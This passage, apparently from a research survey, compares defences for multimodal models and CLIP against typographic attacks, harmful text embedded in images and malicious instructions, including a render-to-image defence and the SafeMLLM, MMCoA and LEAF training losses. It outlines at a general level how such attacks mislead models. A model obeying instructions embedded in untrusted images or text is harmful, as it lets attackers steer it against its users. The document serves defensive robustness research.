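Results for mPLUG-Owl2 suggest that resisting added text and resisting attacks that put harmful text in the image are separate abilities. In *REVAL*, it was the most robust model against added text, with a drop of only 1.24%. Yet before E²AT training, the two attacks with harmful text in the image succeeded against it in 32% and 31% of cases, about as often as against LLaVA. The comparison is rough because the tests use different images and questions.

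Text in the prompt is also a poor substitute for text in the image. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang and Baroian (2026) gave ten models the same malicious instructions as text and in non-text forms such as images. The models followed the text instructions more often. Converting untrusted text into images before it reached the model therefore worked as a defence, even against attackers who adapted to it. The gap shrank after harmless fine-tuning on instructions presented as images. This suggests a risk for joint training that includes reading tasks, which should teach the model to report what a note says rather than do what it says.

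E²AT and SafeMLLM may still train the right parts of the model. Westerhoff and colleagues cite earlier work that traces typographic errors in multimodal language models to the connection between image and language, rather than to a fault in the image encoder. Both defences train that connection. SafeMLLM's loss could be adapted by making "dog" the preferred answer and "cat" the rejected one, and by putting both the misleading note and the pixel perturbation in a real image. Malik and colleagues' results suggest starting from a pixel-robust encoder.

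Researchers could easily test whether the existing versions help by running SCAM on LLaVA before and after SafeMLLM training. They would need to count refusals separately, because a model that refuses to answer lowers its text confusion rate by not giving the misleading word, but it doesn't name the object either.

### MMCoA and LEAF: training on altered captions

MMCoA (multimodal contrastive adversarial training, 2024) and LEAF (2025) also combine image and text robustness, but for CLIP. Here too, the text is what the user gives the text encoder. With $\ell$ for CLIP's contrastive loss, $t$ for a caption and $t'$ for an altered version of it, MMCoA's objective has the form

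$$L_{\text{MMCoA}}=\ell(x+\delta,\,t)+\ell(x,\,t').$$

The first term in MMCoA's loss matches the perturbed image to the original caption, much as TeCoA matches perturbed images to class names. The second matches the clean image to the altered caption. The MMCoA paper tests the method against attacks on the image, on the caption and on both together, but none of these attacks places a misleading word in the image.

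LEAF comes from *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder as well as a robust image encoder. It applies FARE's idea to captions. Let $h_0$ be the original text encoder, $h_\theta$ the one in training, and $E_k(t)$ the set of captions that differ from $t$ by at most $k$ character edits. The loss is

$$L_{\text{LEAF}}=\max_{t'\in E_k(t)}\|h_\theta(t')-h_0(t)\|_2^2.$$

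This keeps the vector for "a photo of a dgo" close to the original vector for "a photo of a dog", which is useful when an attacker can tamper with a search query or a prompt. It doesn't change the image vector of a dog with a "cat" note. The loss also keeps the vectors of correctly spelled class names close to their original values, so a photograph that CLIP labels "cat" because of the note will usually keep that label. Defense-Prefix shows that a change on the text side can reduce this error, but it trains its extra token on images that contain misleading words.
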